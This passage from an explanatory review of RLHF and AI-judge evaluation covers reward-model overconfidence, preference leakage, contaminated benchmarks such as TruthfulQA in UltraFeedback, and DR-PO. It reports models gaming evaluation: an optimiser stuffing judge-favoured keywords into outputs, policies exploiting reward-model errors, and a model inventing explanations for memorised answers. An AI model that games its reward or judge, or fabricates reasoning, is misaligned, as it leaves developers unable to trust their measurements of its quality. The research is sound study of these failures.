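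Retraining the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning would take a great deal of compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead update a small part of it at each step, using the language model's internal activations as an extra input. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a separate AI judge, by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent without any new labels. But the training data for each update pairs the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. The method can help the reward model adapt as the language model's answers change, but if the reward model already ranks a flattering answer above a correct one, the update will reinforce that mistake.

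### An optimiser pointed at an AI judge

Developers increasingly ask a general language model to score answers against written instructions instead of training a reward model. The same problem can arise here without any training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on several months of running such systems at work, one model repeatedly rewrites another model's prompt and keeps each rewrite that does not lower the score.

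One of these systems checked contract clauses against company policy, marked any text that broke it and explained why. An AI judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, but gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, although the system became no more precise at finding defects. The percentages are rough because the test sets for this kind of work had at most 19 cases each, but the rise is too large for small test sets to explain.

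Holding back test cases would not have caught this. On the largest test set, Wahi optimised on 81 cases and held out 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, which is good evidence that the new prompt was not merely fitted to particular contracts. However, the same AI judge scored both groups, so a preamble that the judge favoured would have raised both pass rates.

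Tuning the judge can go wrong in a similar way. Wahi adjusted the instructions for an AI judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 12 of 15 code directories (80 per cent). With the same instructions, the judge matched 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9 per cent). If the 54 include the original 15, it matched only 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning (41 per cent).

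Some of the drop may come from the change of labeller rather than from overfitting, because senior engineers had scored only 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39. The 51.9 per cent is therefore mostly agreement with another model, not with people. Twelve matches out of 15 would also be an imprecise estimate even if nothing had been tuned.

Four attempts to make the scoring instructions stricter or more detailed brought no improvement. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised its agreement with the reference on the full set from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. It still disagreed with the reference for almost half the directories, which leaves many errors that an optimiser could exploit.

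### A judge inside the system it evaluates

The clearest measurement of a judge's double use comes from research on search engines. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used results from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Both human assessors and UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model how relevant a passage is to a query, had graded the passages. Each system received a score between 0 and 1 that is highest when the most relevant passages come first.

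For 60 original systems, UMBRELA and the human assessors produced similar rankings. Dietz and colleagues then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, as a developer might do by building the judge into a search engine, and ranked the systems again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Tau is roughly 1 minus twice the share of system pairs that the rankings put in opposite order, which gives the last figure in the table.

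| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 60 original systems | 0.84 | 8% |
| The same 60 after reordering | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20 after reordering | 0.44 | about 28% |

Reordering improved the results by the human grades, so using the judge inside the system was a good idea, but using it again for the evaluation would be a mistake. After reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, close to perfect, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human grades. Because each list was already sorted by UMBRELA's grades, a system evaluated with those same grades could lose points only for relevant passages it had failed to find.

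Part of the fall in tau may be benign, since reordering makes the systems more alike and similar systems are easier to rank differently. That would not explain scores above 0.95 for systems that people rated around 0.7.

The tau of 0.84 on the original systems would have reassured anyone checking the judge before using it. That figure was accurate for those systems, most of which did not use AI judges, but it did not show how the judge would perform on systems built around it. The earlier worked example had the same problem, because checking a grader on ordinary answers showed nothing about its errors on answers selected with the training scorer.

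### When the judge is related to the training data

A judge can favour a model even if it scored nothing during that model's training. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one, called the student. If they then evaluate the student with the same strong model, or a closely related one, the student has an advantage. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested several judges and found that each was clearly biased towards its own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was hard to detect, especially on subjective questions.

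One likely reason is that language models tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own. Dietz and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 favoured answers from systems based on GPT-4, even when human assessors saw no meaningful difference in quality. A student trained on a model's writing picks up some of its phrasing and structure along with the content, and the judge may reward the resemblance.

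This bias can be present at the first evaluation, even without reward hacking or any optimisation against the judge, and new test questions will not remove it. It matters most when a developer compares two student models with different teachers, since a judge related to one teacher can reverse the result. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation, or taking a vote among several judges that excludes any related to the system being tested. They add that some bias may remain because different companies train their models on overlapping text.

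### Checking the judge with another family, or with people

Using related models for training and evaluation doesn't always change a study's conclusions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model to follow a written set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking some of them. Claude models generated the training data, judged answers for the reward and scored most of the evaluations, so both preference leakage and a shared scoring error could have affected the results.

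To check for this, they rescored a sample of 250 to 300 answers for each of four important measures, using a judge from a different model family. The two judges agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.88 and 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The comparisons between the trained models also came out the same with either judge.

The unchanged comparisons are stronger evidence than the kappa values. Suppose one judge labels half of 300 answers as harmful, and its kappa with a second judge is 0.88. The judges then disagree on 6 per cent of the answers, or 18. If the sample contains 150 answers from each of two models, and all 18 disagreements concern one model and go in the same direction, the judges' harmfulness rates for that model differ by 12 percentage points. Two judges can therefore agree on most answers while one has a bias large enough to change the result,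 and repeating the comparison with the second judge tests for this directly.

This check makes it unlikely that a quirk of Claude's, such as scoring its own phrasing higher, produced the findings on those four measures. It cannot rule out errors that both model families make. The second judge used the same scoring instructions, so any flaw in them would affect both judges. In the earlier worked example, two new judges whose errors each had a correlation of 0.5 with the training scorer's errors would agree on average, and both would overstate the selected answer's quality by half.

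Agreement figures are also unlikely to reveal rare exploits. If a model uses a trick in 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 300 will contain about three examples, too few to change the figure much even if both judges miss the trick every time.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used different models for training and grading. They trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful plans or agreement with their politics. A Llama model played the users and set the reward, while a GPT model scored how far each answer encouraged the harmful plan or echoed the user's politics. The three researchers then rated 150 answers without seeing the GPT model's scores. This precaution matters because Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw an AI's answer first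 tended to agree with it even when it was wrong.

The judge's average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.83, about the same as the 0.82 between one human rater and the other two. Most of the sample came from late in training, when any exploitation of the reward should be easiest to see. Unlike Khursheed and colleagues, the researchers did not repeat their main comparisons with the human ratings, so their check is evidence that the judge is reliable but only indirect evidence for their findings.

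Eshuijs and colleagues also compared both AI judges with a Claude model on 3,300 answers. On a ten-point scale, 82 per cent of the harm scores were within one point of Claude's, but only 12 per cent of the reward scores were. They attribute the low agreement on reward to the subjectivity of the task, since the judge had to guess how much a particular user would like an answer. The harm scores may still be sound, but training with a different simulated user could have produced different behaviour.

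The judge was also too lenient in two of the three settings, compared with the human ratings. On a five-point scale for harm, it gave answers in a simulated therapy app an average of 1.7, while the researchers gave them 2.1. For general advice about risky behaviour, the averages were 2.5 and 3.3. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their main measure, which subtracts the harm score for ordinary users from the score for users who are easier to exploit. A constant error would cancel, but only eight of the 150 answers they rated went to ordinary users, so they could not show that the error was the same for both groups. If the judge is more lenient towards more harmful answers, the true difference is larger than the one they reported.

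The lenient scores would still matter if a release decision depended on a threshold. With a maximum allowed score of 3, the models' general advice would pass under the judge's score of 2.5 but fail under the researchers' score of 3.3.

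## Preference prompts reused as starting points for reinforcement learning

Developers often reuse the prompts from a reward model's training comparisons for reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers to these prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier work took its reinforcement learning prompts either from the reward model's training data or from a general pool of likely user questions.

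Some methods also reuse the answers, having the policy start partway through an answer from the dataset and write the rest. Reusing prompts or answers in this way doesn't put test questions into training, so it doesn't directly inflate the final score. But either can make the reward more or less reliable during training.

### Familiar prompts, unfamiliar answers

A reward model may be overconfident on prompts from its own training data. Suppose three out of four people would prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores should be ln 3, or about 1.1. But if only one person labelled the pair and chose answer 1, the reward model can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gap. A gap of 4 implies that 98 per cent of people would prefer answer 1.

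The size of this gap affects how far reinforcement learning shifts the policy. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by e raised to the gap. The correct gap triples the odds, while the inflated one multiplies them by about 55. The policy then learns too much from one person's choice, including any accidental wording in the chosen answer. This effect follows from the training objective, but none of the studies discussed here measured it.

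The same reward model may still be more accurate on prompts from its training data than on new ones, because it has learned something about what people want from answers to them. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the distribution shift described earlier involves pairs of prompts and answers. Reusing the prompts removes only part of that shift, because the answers still change.

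*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts and answers separately, using questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The reward model was about as good at telling better answers in the dataset from worse ones on the reinforcement learning prompts as on its own benchmark. Two policies of different quality then answered 1,000 of the reinforcement learning prompts, and people judged which answer in each pair was better. The reward model disagreed with them on about 40 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

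Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, since people also disagree with each other about close pairs. Even so, the new answers caused far more trouble than the new prompts. All the prompts came from the same kind of website, so the test provides little evidence about prompts on unfamiliar subjects.

### Changing the policy's prompts

Ivison and colleagues tested a larger change in the prompts' subject. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with four reward models. These had either 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by AI, or on a broader mixture that included it. To improve the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they tried 20,000 prompts from each of three sources: UltraFeedback, various mathematics datasets, and GSM8K's own training problems.

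With GSM8K's training problems as prompts, both larger reward models produced large gains, and the best policy's score rose from 46 to 62 per cent. The smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did better with UltraFeedback prompts than with either set of mathematics prompts, even though the mathematics prompts were closer to the test. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this reward model generalised poorly to unseen prompts. The result is a reason to reuse prompts when the reward model is weak. GSM8K checks final answers against known solutions, so the reward model's errors could not inflate the score.

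A second experiment supports this explanation less strongly. The team replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, keeping the total at 60,908, and averaged the results over a wide range of benchmarks.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Mixed prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback only | 62.2 | 61.9 | −0.3 |
| 13 billion, broader mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 | −0.7 |
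| 70 billion, UltraFeedback only | 62.8 | 62.4 | −0.4 |
| 70 billion, broader mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 | −0.7 |

The reward models trained only on UltraFeedback lost the least, though the differences are small. If unfamiliar prompts were the main problem, those models should have lost the most. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, and that adding mathematics and code left less training for other tasks. Changing the source of the prompts changes their subject and difficulty as well as their familiarity, so neither experiment isolates the effect of overlap.

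### Starting from a partly written answer

Dataset Reset Policy Optimization, or DR-PO, reuses answers on purpose. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, asked whether existing data could still help after the reward model had learned from it. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on labelled comparisons.
2. Take a random answer from a dataset of written answers and cut it off at a random point.
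3. Give the policy the prompt and the first part of the answer, and let it write the rest.
4. Score the result with the reward model, and subtract a penalty if the policy has drifted from the fine-tuned model it started as.
5. Update the policy and return to step 2.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy writes the whole answer before it receives a score. If it usually begins badly, it gets little practice at continuing a good answer, and one score at the end doesn't show which part was bad. DR-PO gives the policy good beginnings to continue. This is easy with a language model, because returning to any point in an answer only requires feeding in the text up to that point.

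The theory behind DR-PO depends on coverage. The data covers a policy if the fine-tuned model that wrote the data has a reasonable chance of writing any answer the policy would write. Chang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and suitable settings, DR-PO performs at least nearly as well as any covered policy. The guarantee applies to the true reward behind people's choices, not just to the reward model's scores.

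The proof also shows how much more data is needed as coverage gets worse. Let C be the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability of writing an answer and the fine-tuned model's. With M labelled comparisons, one part of the possible shortfall is proportional to √(C/M). Suppose the comparison policy writes an excellent answer once in 100 attempts, while the fine-tuned model writes it once in 10,000. C is then at least 100, so keeping this part of the shortfall the same takes at least 100 times as many comparisons as when C is 1. If the fine-tuned model would never write the answer, the guarantee does not apply.

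Another part of the shortfall can grow as training continues or the drift penalty weakens, which is the overoptimisation problem from the previous section. The proof also assumes that annotators' labels are noisy but follow the true reward, so the guarantee does not cover a bias that annotators share.

### What DR-PO gained

The main experiment used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts that a model must summarise. The reward model learned from human comparisons of summaries. For reinforcement learning, the team used a companion dataset of posts with human-written summaries, and started every training attempt partway through one of these summaries. The model had already been fine-tuned on the same summaries. On this task, DR-PO therefore reused fine-tuning data as start states, rather than the summaries that people had compared.

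GPT-4, which was not used to set the reward, compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones on 600 test posts. The table includes DPO, which does not use a reward model.

| Method | Wins against human summaries (%) | Reward model score | Divergence from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6 | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6 | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3 | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 | 1.52 | 16.8 |

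PPO and DR-PO used the same posts and reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the partly written summaries. DR-PO earned a higher reward, and a separate judge also scored it higher, with almost no extra drift, which is a good sign that the gain was real. The eight-point gap in win rate is unlikely to be due to chance, because each win rate has a sampling error of about two percentage points and the results are averages over three training runs.

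It is less clear what GPT-4 was rewarding. The reward model agreed with the human label on only about 66 per cent of TL;DR comparisons, which left many errors for a policy to exploit. Two DR-PO summaries printed in the paper nearly copy the titles of the posts, and in another example GPT-4 preferred the DR-PO summary because it had more detail than the human one. A few examples can't show whether either pattern was common, and a copied title can be a fair summary. Human ratings would have been a better check than another AI judge.

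Starting from partly written summaries helped even when only some attempts did so, and a higher proportion generally helped more. In single training runs, the win rate was 60.7 per cent when no attempts started this way, 66.5 per cent when half did, 64.3 per cent when three quarters did, and 68.5 per cent when all did. Given the dip at three quarters, the exact proportion may matter less than these figures suggest.

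Starting from existing summaries could have made the model imitate one dataset too closely. To check for this, Chang, Zhan and colleagues tested the policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. DR-PO beat the human summaries 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for PPO and 10.5 per cent for a model fine-tuned on those news articles. All three did poorly, but reusing the summaries did not appear to make DR-PO generalise worse than PPO.

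The team also tested DR-PO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. It supplied both the fine-tuning examples and the comparisons for the reward model, so it filled more roles than either TL;DR dataset. At model sizes of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated DR-PO's answers above those of PPO, DPO and fine-tuning alone. In both experiments the reuse was deliberate and seems to have helped. Different stages of training shared data, while a separate judge scored answers to held-out prompts.

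### Problems the policy has already seen

Reuse can do more harm when a problem has one correct answer and the model has memorized it. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) studies "Pre-RL data overlap", in which reinforcement learning includes problems the model already saw in pretraining or fine-tuning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it by giving the memorized answer with an invented explanation.

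Lin and colleagues traced the sources of several popular reinforcement learning datasets and found that many came from older collections often used in earlier training. DeepScaleR, for example, draws on past problems from American mathematics competitions. Shared sources make overlap between training stages likely, but don't show which problems a particular model has seen.

For their main experiments, they created the overlap themselves by fine-tuning the model and then running reinforcement learning on the same problems. They took about 5,000 problems each from DeepScaleR and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those the model could already solve more than half the time. They fine-tuned the model mostly on the final answers, including explanations for only 20 per cent of the problems.

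Reinforcement learning improved accuracy, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's average over the medical benchmarks from 47.4 per cent after fine-tuning to 53.0 per cent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro compared explanations that led to correct answers on the MedQA training questions, and rated those from the model trained with reinforcement learning below those from the fine-tuned model. In one example, which a developer who tracked only final answers would have counted as a success, the model trained with reinforcement learning chose the right culture medium for whooping cough but named the wrong bacterium, then attributed the whooping cough toxin's effects to that bacterium.

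Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that the model already had the answer before it reasoned. They used the model's probabilities to compare reasoning followed by the answer with the answer followed by reasoning. A large positive gap means the reasoning-first order fits better. On the overlapping mathematics problems, the gap fell from 6.08 after fine-tuning to 0.93 after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which they treated as uncontaminated, it fell only from 6.92 to 4.28.

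This pattern fits recall, but MATH-500 may not be a clean comparison. The paper cites evidence that a related Qwen model could reproduce more than half of a sample of problems from MATH, the collection MATH-500 comes from. The main comparisons also don't include a model trained on equally hard problems it had not seen before. Rewarding final answers might weaken explanations even without overlap, and fine-tuning mostly on answers without reasoning might have taught the model to skip reasoning. The experiment shows that the combination is harmful, but not how much of the harm came from overlap.

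Their remedy, called HIPPO, keeps the overlapping problems and changes the reward. For each correct attempt, the same model writes eight solutions with the answer in its prompt, to imitate the reasoning of a model that has already learned the answer. A small AI judge compares the original attempt with each of these solutions, and the attempt gets a bonus if the judge prefers it in more than half the comparisons.

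Compared with standard reinforcement learning, HIPPO raised the average score from 54.0 to 55.5 for the model trained on mathematics and from 53.0 to 55.4 for the one trained on medicine. Without one set of genetics questions, where the score rose from 25.0 to 32.8, the average medical gain would have been 1.2 points instead of 2.4. Gemini, which did not set the reward, also rated the explanations as better. The accuracy gains are modest, and running the extra judge and generating the extra solutions add computation to training.

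When a developer reuses preference prompts for reinforcement learning, the reward model has seen them before, and its scores may be distorted. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, it is instead the policy that has seen the problems, so it can earn an accurate score for the wrong reason. A pipeline that uses one dataset for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning can have both problems.

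### How developers choose their prompts

For InstructGPT, its 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, OpenAI split a general pool of user prompts by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. This kept familiarity with particular users from inflating test scores, but it still allowed the reward model and the policy to learn from the same users' prompts.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used separate prompts for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a reward model on 150,000 labelled examples and used 1.25 million prompts for reinforcement learning. To improve generalisation, they excluded any prompts used in fine-tuning, apparently meaning the reward model's. But both sets came mainly from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so the reinforcement learning prompts were new but similar in kind. The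 paper's main ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, did not test whether separating the prompts helped.

Prompt selection can also target reward hacking directly. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts to an original one million, but the trained model did not improve. Their reward model scored each answer against a reference answer, with a score above 0.5 rating the model's answer as better. Answers to about 90 per cent of the added prompts scored above 0.5. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and used tricks that raised their scores. Reward hacking was more frequent and more serious at higher scores.

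They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added them to the original million. They also put coding and mathematics problems first in training because the rewards for these are more reliable. Together, the two changes raised the score on their own evaluation by 1.1 points over training on the original prompts. That figure does not measure the effect of prompt selection alone.

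The same reward model filtered the prompts and scored the answers, as the AI judge did in Amazon's Rufus-Air. But Shen and colleagues discarded the high-scoring prompts, which should remove many cases where the reward model scored answers too high, rather than concentrate them. The filter may also keep prompts where the reward model scored good answers too low, and training on these could teach the policy to avoid such answers.

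Lu and colleagues instead removed the prompts on which people and the reward model disagreed, and training on the rest gave better results. People can catch reward scores that are too high or too low, but having them rate every prompt is expensive. An automatic substitute looked for prompts where the policy was likely to write answers that the reward model misjudged, and it improved results by 4.5 per cent.

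### Isolating the effect of overlap

None of these studies isolates the effect of prompt overlap on reward hacking, and a direct test may not exist yet. Ivison and colleagues come closest, but they changed the subject of the prompts as well as whether the prompts had appeared in the preference data.

A cleaner experiment would remove near-duplicates from one large pool of prompts and divide it at random into sets A, B and C. Researchers would train one reward model on comparisons for A and another on the same number for B. They would then use each reward model to train one policy on the prompts in A and another on those in B, and test all four policies on C. The policies' fine-tuning data would have to exclude all three sets, so that only the reward models had seen any of the prompts before reinforcement learning. A much stronger reward model could score the policies' answers at regular intervals,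 as in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, and people could check a sample for errors that it shares with the other two reward models.

Suppose the true quality of the answers to C came out like this:

| Reward model trained on | Policy practised on A | Policy practised on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Familiar prompts seem to add 0.20 with the first reward model and subtract 0.05 with the second. Averaging the two gives an estimated benefit of 0.075, with each practice set and each reward model used once in the familiar condition and once in the unfamiliar one. Most of the original 0.20 came from A being the better practice set.

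To measure reward hacking, the researchers would also compare how fast the training reward and true quality rose in each case, at the same distance from the starting model. If reward models are overconfident on familiar prompts, the gap between training reward and true quality should grow larger on those prompts. Training would have to continue until quality began to fall, since a short run could miss a difference that appears only under strong optimisation.

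It would also be worth varying how many passes the reward model makes over its comparisons, because repetition gives it more chance to memorise them. This may matter little, since four passes gave the same true quality as one in the 2022 experiments. But those experiments did not compare familiar with unfamiliar prompts, so a benefit on one kind could have hidden a loss on the other.

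## Benchmark questions inside preference data: UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward

Preference data can also overlap with the benchmark used to evaluate the resulting model. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, contained questions from a language model benchmark. The dataset used to train the Skywork-Reward models contained prompts from a reward model benchmark. In both cases, developers trained on the overlapping prompts without realising it, and an outside researcher helped uncover the overlap.

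### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Developers use it to check whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so a higher score looks like an improvement in truthfulness.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, deliberately included all the TruthfulQA questions because they wanted prompts that test truthfulness. Their dataset has 63,967 prompts from six public sources. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They explained that TruthfulQA's reference answers made it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether an answer was as confident as it should be. Their contamination check looked for overlap with three other sets of prompts, and they left further decontamination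 to users.

The contamination became a problem when other teams trained models on UltraFeedback and then reported TruthfulQA scores. One of these models was Zephyr, a small chat model from Hugging Face that many developers copied. Nathan Lambert, who was building a similar model at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), raised the problem on a leaderboard's discussion page, posting as natolambert in the thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models but closed the thread after nobody supplied one. In *RLHF progress*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that Zephyr and Ai2's Tulu 2 had both trained on TruthfulQA questions and had some of the best scores on the benchmark.

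The data company Argilla had used UltraFeedback for its model Notus. An Argilla employee, alvarobartt, added a warning to the model's page that its TruthfulQA score was probably inaccurate, and credited the Ai2 researchers with the discovery. Argilla's collection *preference datasets for dpo* now includes a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and Ai2 published another. These versions help only developers who switch to them. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, the Hugging Face user YodelJudo later asked the makers of another model, which was trained on a reformatted copy of the original dataset, whether they had filtered the questions out.

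UltraFeedback contained the exact questions, so a search for shared eight-word sequences was enough to find them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists other overlaps found with the same kind of search, including one between WildChat and safety evaluations.

### How a question and a preference label can raise a score

Suppose one of the questions is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Some of the four answers say it does, and the others say it doesn't. GPT-4, which could apparently consult the reference answer, gives higher scores to the answers that say it doesn't. Preference training then makes the model more likely to deny the link, so it learns the correct answer to a test question without being trained to copy the reference answer.

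For example, in the multiple-choice version of the test, the score can be the share of probability that the model gives to the true options. If the model starts with 40 per cent on the true options and training raises their log-odds by 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 and the score on that question rises to 64 per cent. In practice, the answers in the training data are worded differently from the test options, so only part of the change would carry over. GPT-4's mistakes would also carry over and lower the score on the questions it got wrong.

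Some of the gain could be real, because comparing answers about misconceptions may teach a model to avoid repeating them in general, including on new questions of the same kind. To separate real improvement from inflation, researchers could train one model on the original dataset and another on a cleaned version, then compare them on TruthfulQA and on newly written questions. None of the sources here reports such a comparison, so the size of the inflation remains unknown. Zephyr's score of 57.5 and Notus's 54.4 can't be used to estimate it, because both models had trained on the questions.

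Even if contamination seldom reorders a whole leaderboard, a modest effect could change which of two close models ranks higher. Notus led Zephyr by 0.74 points on a leaderboard that averaged seven tests. A gain of about five points from contamination on TruthfulQA alone would produce a lead of that size.

Another overlap remains after the TruthfulQA prompts are deleted. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judged the main chat evaluations of Zephyr and Tulu 2. Lambert called this a "hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". The largest Tulu 2 model's win rate on AlpacaEval, one of these evaluations, rose by five points during the first pass through the preference data and by another four during the second. Lambert could not tell whether such gains reflected the improvements the team wanted.

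### From a synthetic dataset into RewardBench

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. It has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 82,000 comparisons selected from public datasets. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

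About a third of the comparisons came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. The Magpie method gives a chat model the start of a conversation with the user's message left blank, and the model writes a plausible request and then answers it. Lambert found that Magpie Ultra was contaminated with benchmark questions, and published the evidence as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He "would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated", and contamination does seem unlikely when nobody supplies the prompts.

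Meta's Llama 3.1 405B generated the Magpie Ultra prompts. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained it on some of the prompts that also appear in RewardBench, and that it then reproduced them. This could have happened without training on RewardBench itself, because some RewardBench prompts came from an earlier benchmark, LLMBar, which took some of its prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Exactly how the overlap arose is still unclear.

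Lambert's script flags any training prompt that shares a sequence of 7 to 13 words (an n-gram) with a RewardBench prompt. In the Skywork data, it flagged 5,402 training prompts, which matched 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark. Of those RewardBench prompts, 530 were mathematics or coding problems.

Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra and released the rest as version 0.2. This cut the number of flagged training prompts by 92 per cent, from 5,402 to 445. But the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32 per cent, from 673 to 460, because one training prompt can match several test prompts. The team thought the remaining matches, scattered across the other sources, were probably harmless.

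They then retrained both models on the cleaned data, and the average scores went up.

| RewardBench score (%) | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |

Scores in Reasoning, which contains the mathematics and coding problems, rose in both models after the overlap was removed. If the overlap had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them, especially in Reasoning. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. The changes in the averages are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign of inflation.

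A likely reason is that the two datasets shared prompts but not answers. Llama wrote the answers in Magpie Ultra, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose between them. A reward model trained on a prompt still has to work out which of RewardBench's two answers is better. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs even had preference labels that conflicted with the benchmark's. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, the labels favored answers consistent with the same facts that TruthfulQA tests.

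The amount of overlap also predicted the score poorly. Another popular collection, Preference 700K, had 15,349 flagged prompts matching 800 RewardBench prompts, but reward models trained on it from the same two base models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 per cent.

Information about a benchmark can also reach training through the choice of data, and a search for shared text would not reveal the resulting overfitting. After the first release, Liu and colleagues filtered their dataset further and added new examples, which raised the two averages to 95.5 and 96.8 per cent. They did not release these models, partly because they could not tell whether the gains were genuine or came from overfitting to RewardBench.

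### A probe of Skywork-Reward-V2

The same team's much larger successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained eight reward models on 26 million comparisons. An experimental flagship version also learned from comparisons that the team's filters had removed, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This version beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

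In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang thought the results seemed too good because the flagship model had improved on all seven benchmarks, even though scores on some of them barely correlate with one another. The team had not released its training data, so Wang could not search it for benchmark items and instead looked for a symptom of overfitting.

JudgeBench, one of the seven, tests whether a reward model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. The choice still appeared elsewhere in each answer, so the edit should make little difference to a reward model that scores answers on their content.

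| Reward model | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 original, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 cleaned, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The flagship lost 13.6 points and fell behind its closest sibling, while the other models lost about five. This suggests that the flagship depended on the format of JudgeBench's questions more than the others did, but it does not show that those questions were in its training data. Wang called contamination possible but not definite, and there are several other explanations.

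Chance could explain the difference between the two models. After the edit, the flagship model got 21 fewer questions right and the related Llama model got seven fewer. If neither model corrected any earlier wrong answers, the difference of 14 is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence. But these are net figures. If each model also corrected ten wrong answers and got ten more questions wrong, the net figures would be the same, but the difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. Wang published the totals but not the changes on individual questions.

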